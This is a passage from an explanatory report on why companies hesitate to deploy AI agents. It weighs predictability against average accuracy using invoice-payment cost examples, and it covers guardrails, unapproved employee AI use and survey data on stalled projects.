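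Salesforce executives disagree about what the change means. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive: "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". She pointed to the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, rejected the idea of lost trust in an interview with Morgan for *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*. He said that the model alone had never been sufficient, and that customers were asking for more control as they moved from experiments to real work. In financial services or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay".

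In both accounts, the company has taken decisions away from the model, and customers lose flexibility. Given the €6,260 invoice for third-floor delivery, an agent that chooses its own steps might find the clerk's email and prepare the right payment, while the fixed procedure passes the invoice back to her. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) reports a similar warning from the company's president, Sabastian Niles, that eliminating every false answer might make the model less creative.

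Fixed steps also weaken the case for buying an agent. If the office can write down every step, older automation software may do most of the job for less. The model is then worth paying for mainly when the input is messy, such as PDFs in a hundred different layouts.

Salesforce says more than 18,500 customers are adopting or deploying Agentforce. The figure doesn't show how many chose it for Agent Script or how many use it daily.

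### What predictability is worth in money

The most direct saving is in checking the agent's work. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month, and a manager needs two minutes to review each draft. If her time costs €45 an hour, reviewing them all costs €1,500. If she knows that the agent makes mistakes only on credit notes, and there are 100 of them, she can review only those for €150. Knowing where the agent fails saves €1,350 a month, even if it fails as often as before.

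Predictability can also matter more than the average success rate. Suppose two agents can release payments without review, and each invoice handled correctly saves €4 of a clerk's time. Agent A gets 98% right. Most of its mistakes cost €10 to fix, but about once a month it pays a €6,180 invoice to the wrong account, and the money is lost. Agent B gets 95% right and always stops and hands the rest to the clerk, which costs €10 per invoice.

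| Per month | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices handled correctly | 980 | 950 |
| Time saved | €3,920 | €3,800 |
| Minor failures | 19, costing €190 | 50, costing €500 |
| Payments to the wrong account | 1, costing €6,180 | None |
| Net value | −€2,450 | €3,300 |

Agent A has fewer than half as many failures as B, yet the company would lose money by using it. If A made no wrong payments, it would be worth €3,720 a month, €420 more than B. A single wrong payment costs the company nearly 15 months of this advantage. A is therefore the better choice only if it makes fewer than about one wrong payment per 14,700 invoices.

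The company can hardly establish this by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, it would have to see A handle about 44,000 invoices without a wrong payment, which is almost four years of A's normal work.

It can limit the loss much more easily. If software sends every payment above €430 to a manager, the one wrong payment a month costs at most €430, and A is worth at least as much as B, before counting the manager's time. This may be why 83% of Caylent's respondents rated stronger guardrails at least as important as a more intelligent model for speeding up adoption. A buyer who can limit the damage doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate as precisely.

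Forrester uses the term "trust tax" for the expense of logging every autonomous action and being able to defend it to an auditor, and considers the tax too high at present. An agent that takes the same steps every time should cost less to audit, because the auditor can check the procedure once and then sample the invoices.

A finance department can budget for an agent whose costs vary randomly from run to run. Suppose a normal run costs €0.20 in model fees, but in one run out of 20 the agent gets stuck, repeats itself and costs €5. The expected bill for 1,000 invoices is €440, and if the agent gets stuck at random, the bill will usually be between about €370 and €510. The danger is a change that affects every run, such as a new layout on the supplier's website, which could raise the bill to €5,000. A spending limit on each run prevents this, though the clerk then has to finish the invoices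 the agent abandons.

### The case for moving faster

If Agent B is worth €3,300 a month, a company that spends another six months deciding gives up €19,800. It also learns nothing about how the agent handles the company's invoices, which no published benchmark measures. But agents are improving, and a company that waited from 2025 to 2026 could buy a browser agent that resists prompt injection far better. Waiting makes more sense when a mistake could be very expensive than when the agent only prepares drafts.

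Some organizations that use agents widely report gains. Tinkoff and colleagues use the term "high performers" for the 6% of their respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. In most business functions, high performers were more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents.

There were only 92 high performers, however, and they judged their own results. They also differed from the others in ways that could explain the profits. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, and they spent more on AI. Although they used AI widely, they were much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions, and they more often had rules for when a person must check a model's output.

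Purchasing decisions are a stronger sign of real gains. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same functions itself with coding agents. These organizations are relying on the agents' work, although the survey doesn't show how well the in-house software performs.

### Employees who don't wait for approval

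Employees may use an agent even if their company has refused to adopt it. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that a similar share, two-thirds, used unapproved tools, and that workers were sharing sensitive business and customer information with public AI services.

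Both figures cover AI tools in general, so they include employees who only paste a letter into a chatbot as well as those who give an agent access to the company's mailbox. The share using unapproved agents is probably much smaller, but their reasons are likely to be similar. A clerk with 200 invoices to process may forward them to her own computer if the approved agent can only suggest matches and a free one at home can finish the job.

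Kakao's ban covers the company's network and work devices, so it wouldn't stop employees from using agents for work on personal devices outside that network. The company would then be worse off than if it had approved a limited agent, because it would have no record of what the agent did, no permission checks and no way to stop it. In *Why staff using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work could create problems*, Abigael (2026) reports that experts warn such "shadow AI" can lead to data breaches and urge companies to find out which tools their employees use.

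A ban can be worthwhile even if some employees use unapproved agents, because it stops those who follow rules and allows the company to act against those who don't. It is more likely to work if the company also offers an approved agent that can do most of what people want. Goldman's traders may be an example of the risk of unapproved use, since they have already seen what the withdrawn tools can do. But the bank has its own AI assistant, and nobody has reported that the traders turned to unapproved tools.

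### Other reasons why projects stall

Many agent projects might have stalled even if the agents had been perfectly predictable. In a separate Deloitte survey on readiness for agents, 72% of leaders said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70% didn't feel they could trust and govern agents, and 67% found integration too costly and complex. These shares are too close to single out a main cause. In the Harvard survey, security and privacy came first at 31%, followed by the quality of output data at 23%, and unready business processes and limited technology at 22% each.

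Forrester treats money as the main concern. It argues that most companies can't justify moving an agent into production for anything beyond narrow savings, and that this uncertainty keeps projects in the pilot stage. McKinsey's survey results are consistent with this. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% reported any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. One in five said operating costs had limited their use of AI, and about one in ten said this of agents in particular. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, explains that the price per token has fallen but companies' token use has grown even faster.

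These explanations overlap with the demand for predictability. If a manager has to check every draft, the review costs €1,500 a month and the project shows a poor return. The failure is recorded as financial, but the project might have succeeded if she had known which drafts to check. Bad data can also look like unpredictability. An agent that finds two addresses for one supplier may choose differently on different days, and the office will call it unreliable when the fault is in the supplier register.

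Differences in agent use between business functions don't show whether these concerns drive adoption either. Coding agents are common, which fits the idea that companies adopt agents where mistakes are easy to fix, since programmers can test code and restore an earlier version. But software is also where agents are most capable and where many technology companies expect the greatest value. Tinkoff and colleagues favour the explanation based on value. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar projects that differ only in how predictable the agent is, and none of these surveys does that.

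In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, citing rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* cites this forecast but says that Gartner named reliability as the top barrier. Salesforce has an interest in emphasizing reliability, since its guide recommends Agent Script.

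The forecast still has a year to run. The closest figure so far is from Enterprise Management Associates, whose respondents had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. This figure doesn't test the forecast directly, because a paused pilot may restart and many projects never had a pilot. Many cancellations wouldn't necessarily be a bad result, either. An office that tries an agent on 300 invoices, finds that it can't limit the losses, and cancels the project has spent very little to avoid a €6,180 mistake.
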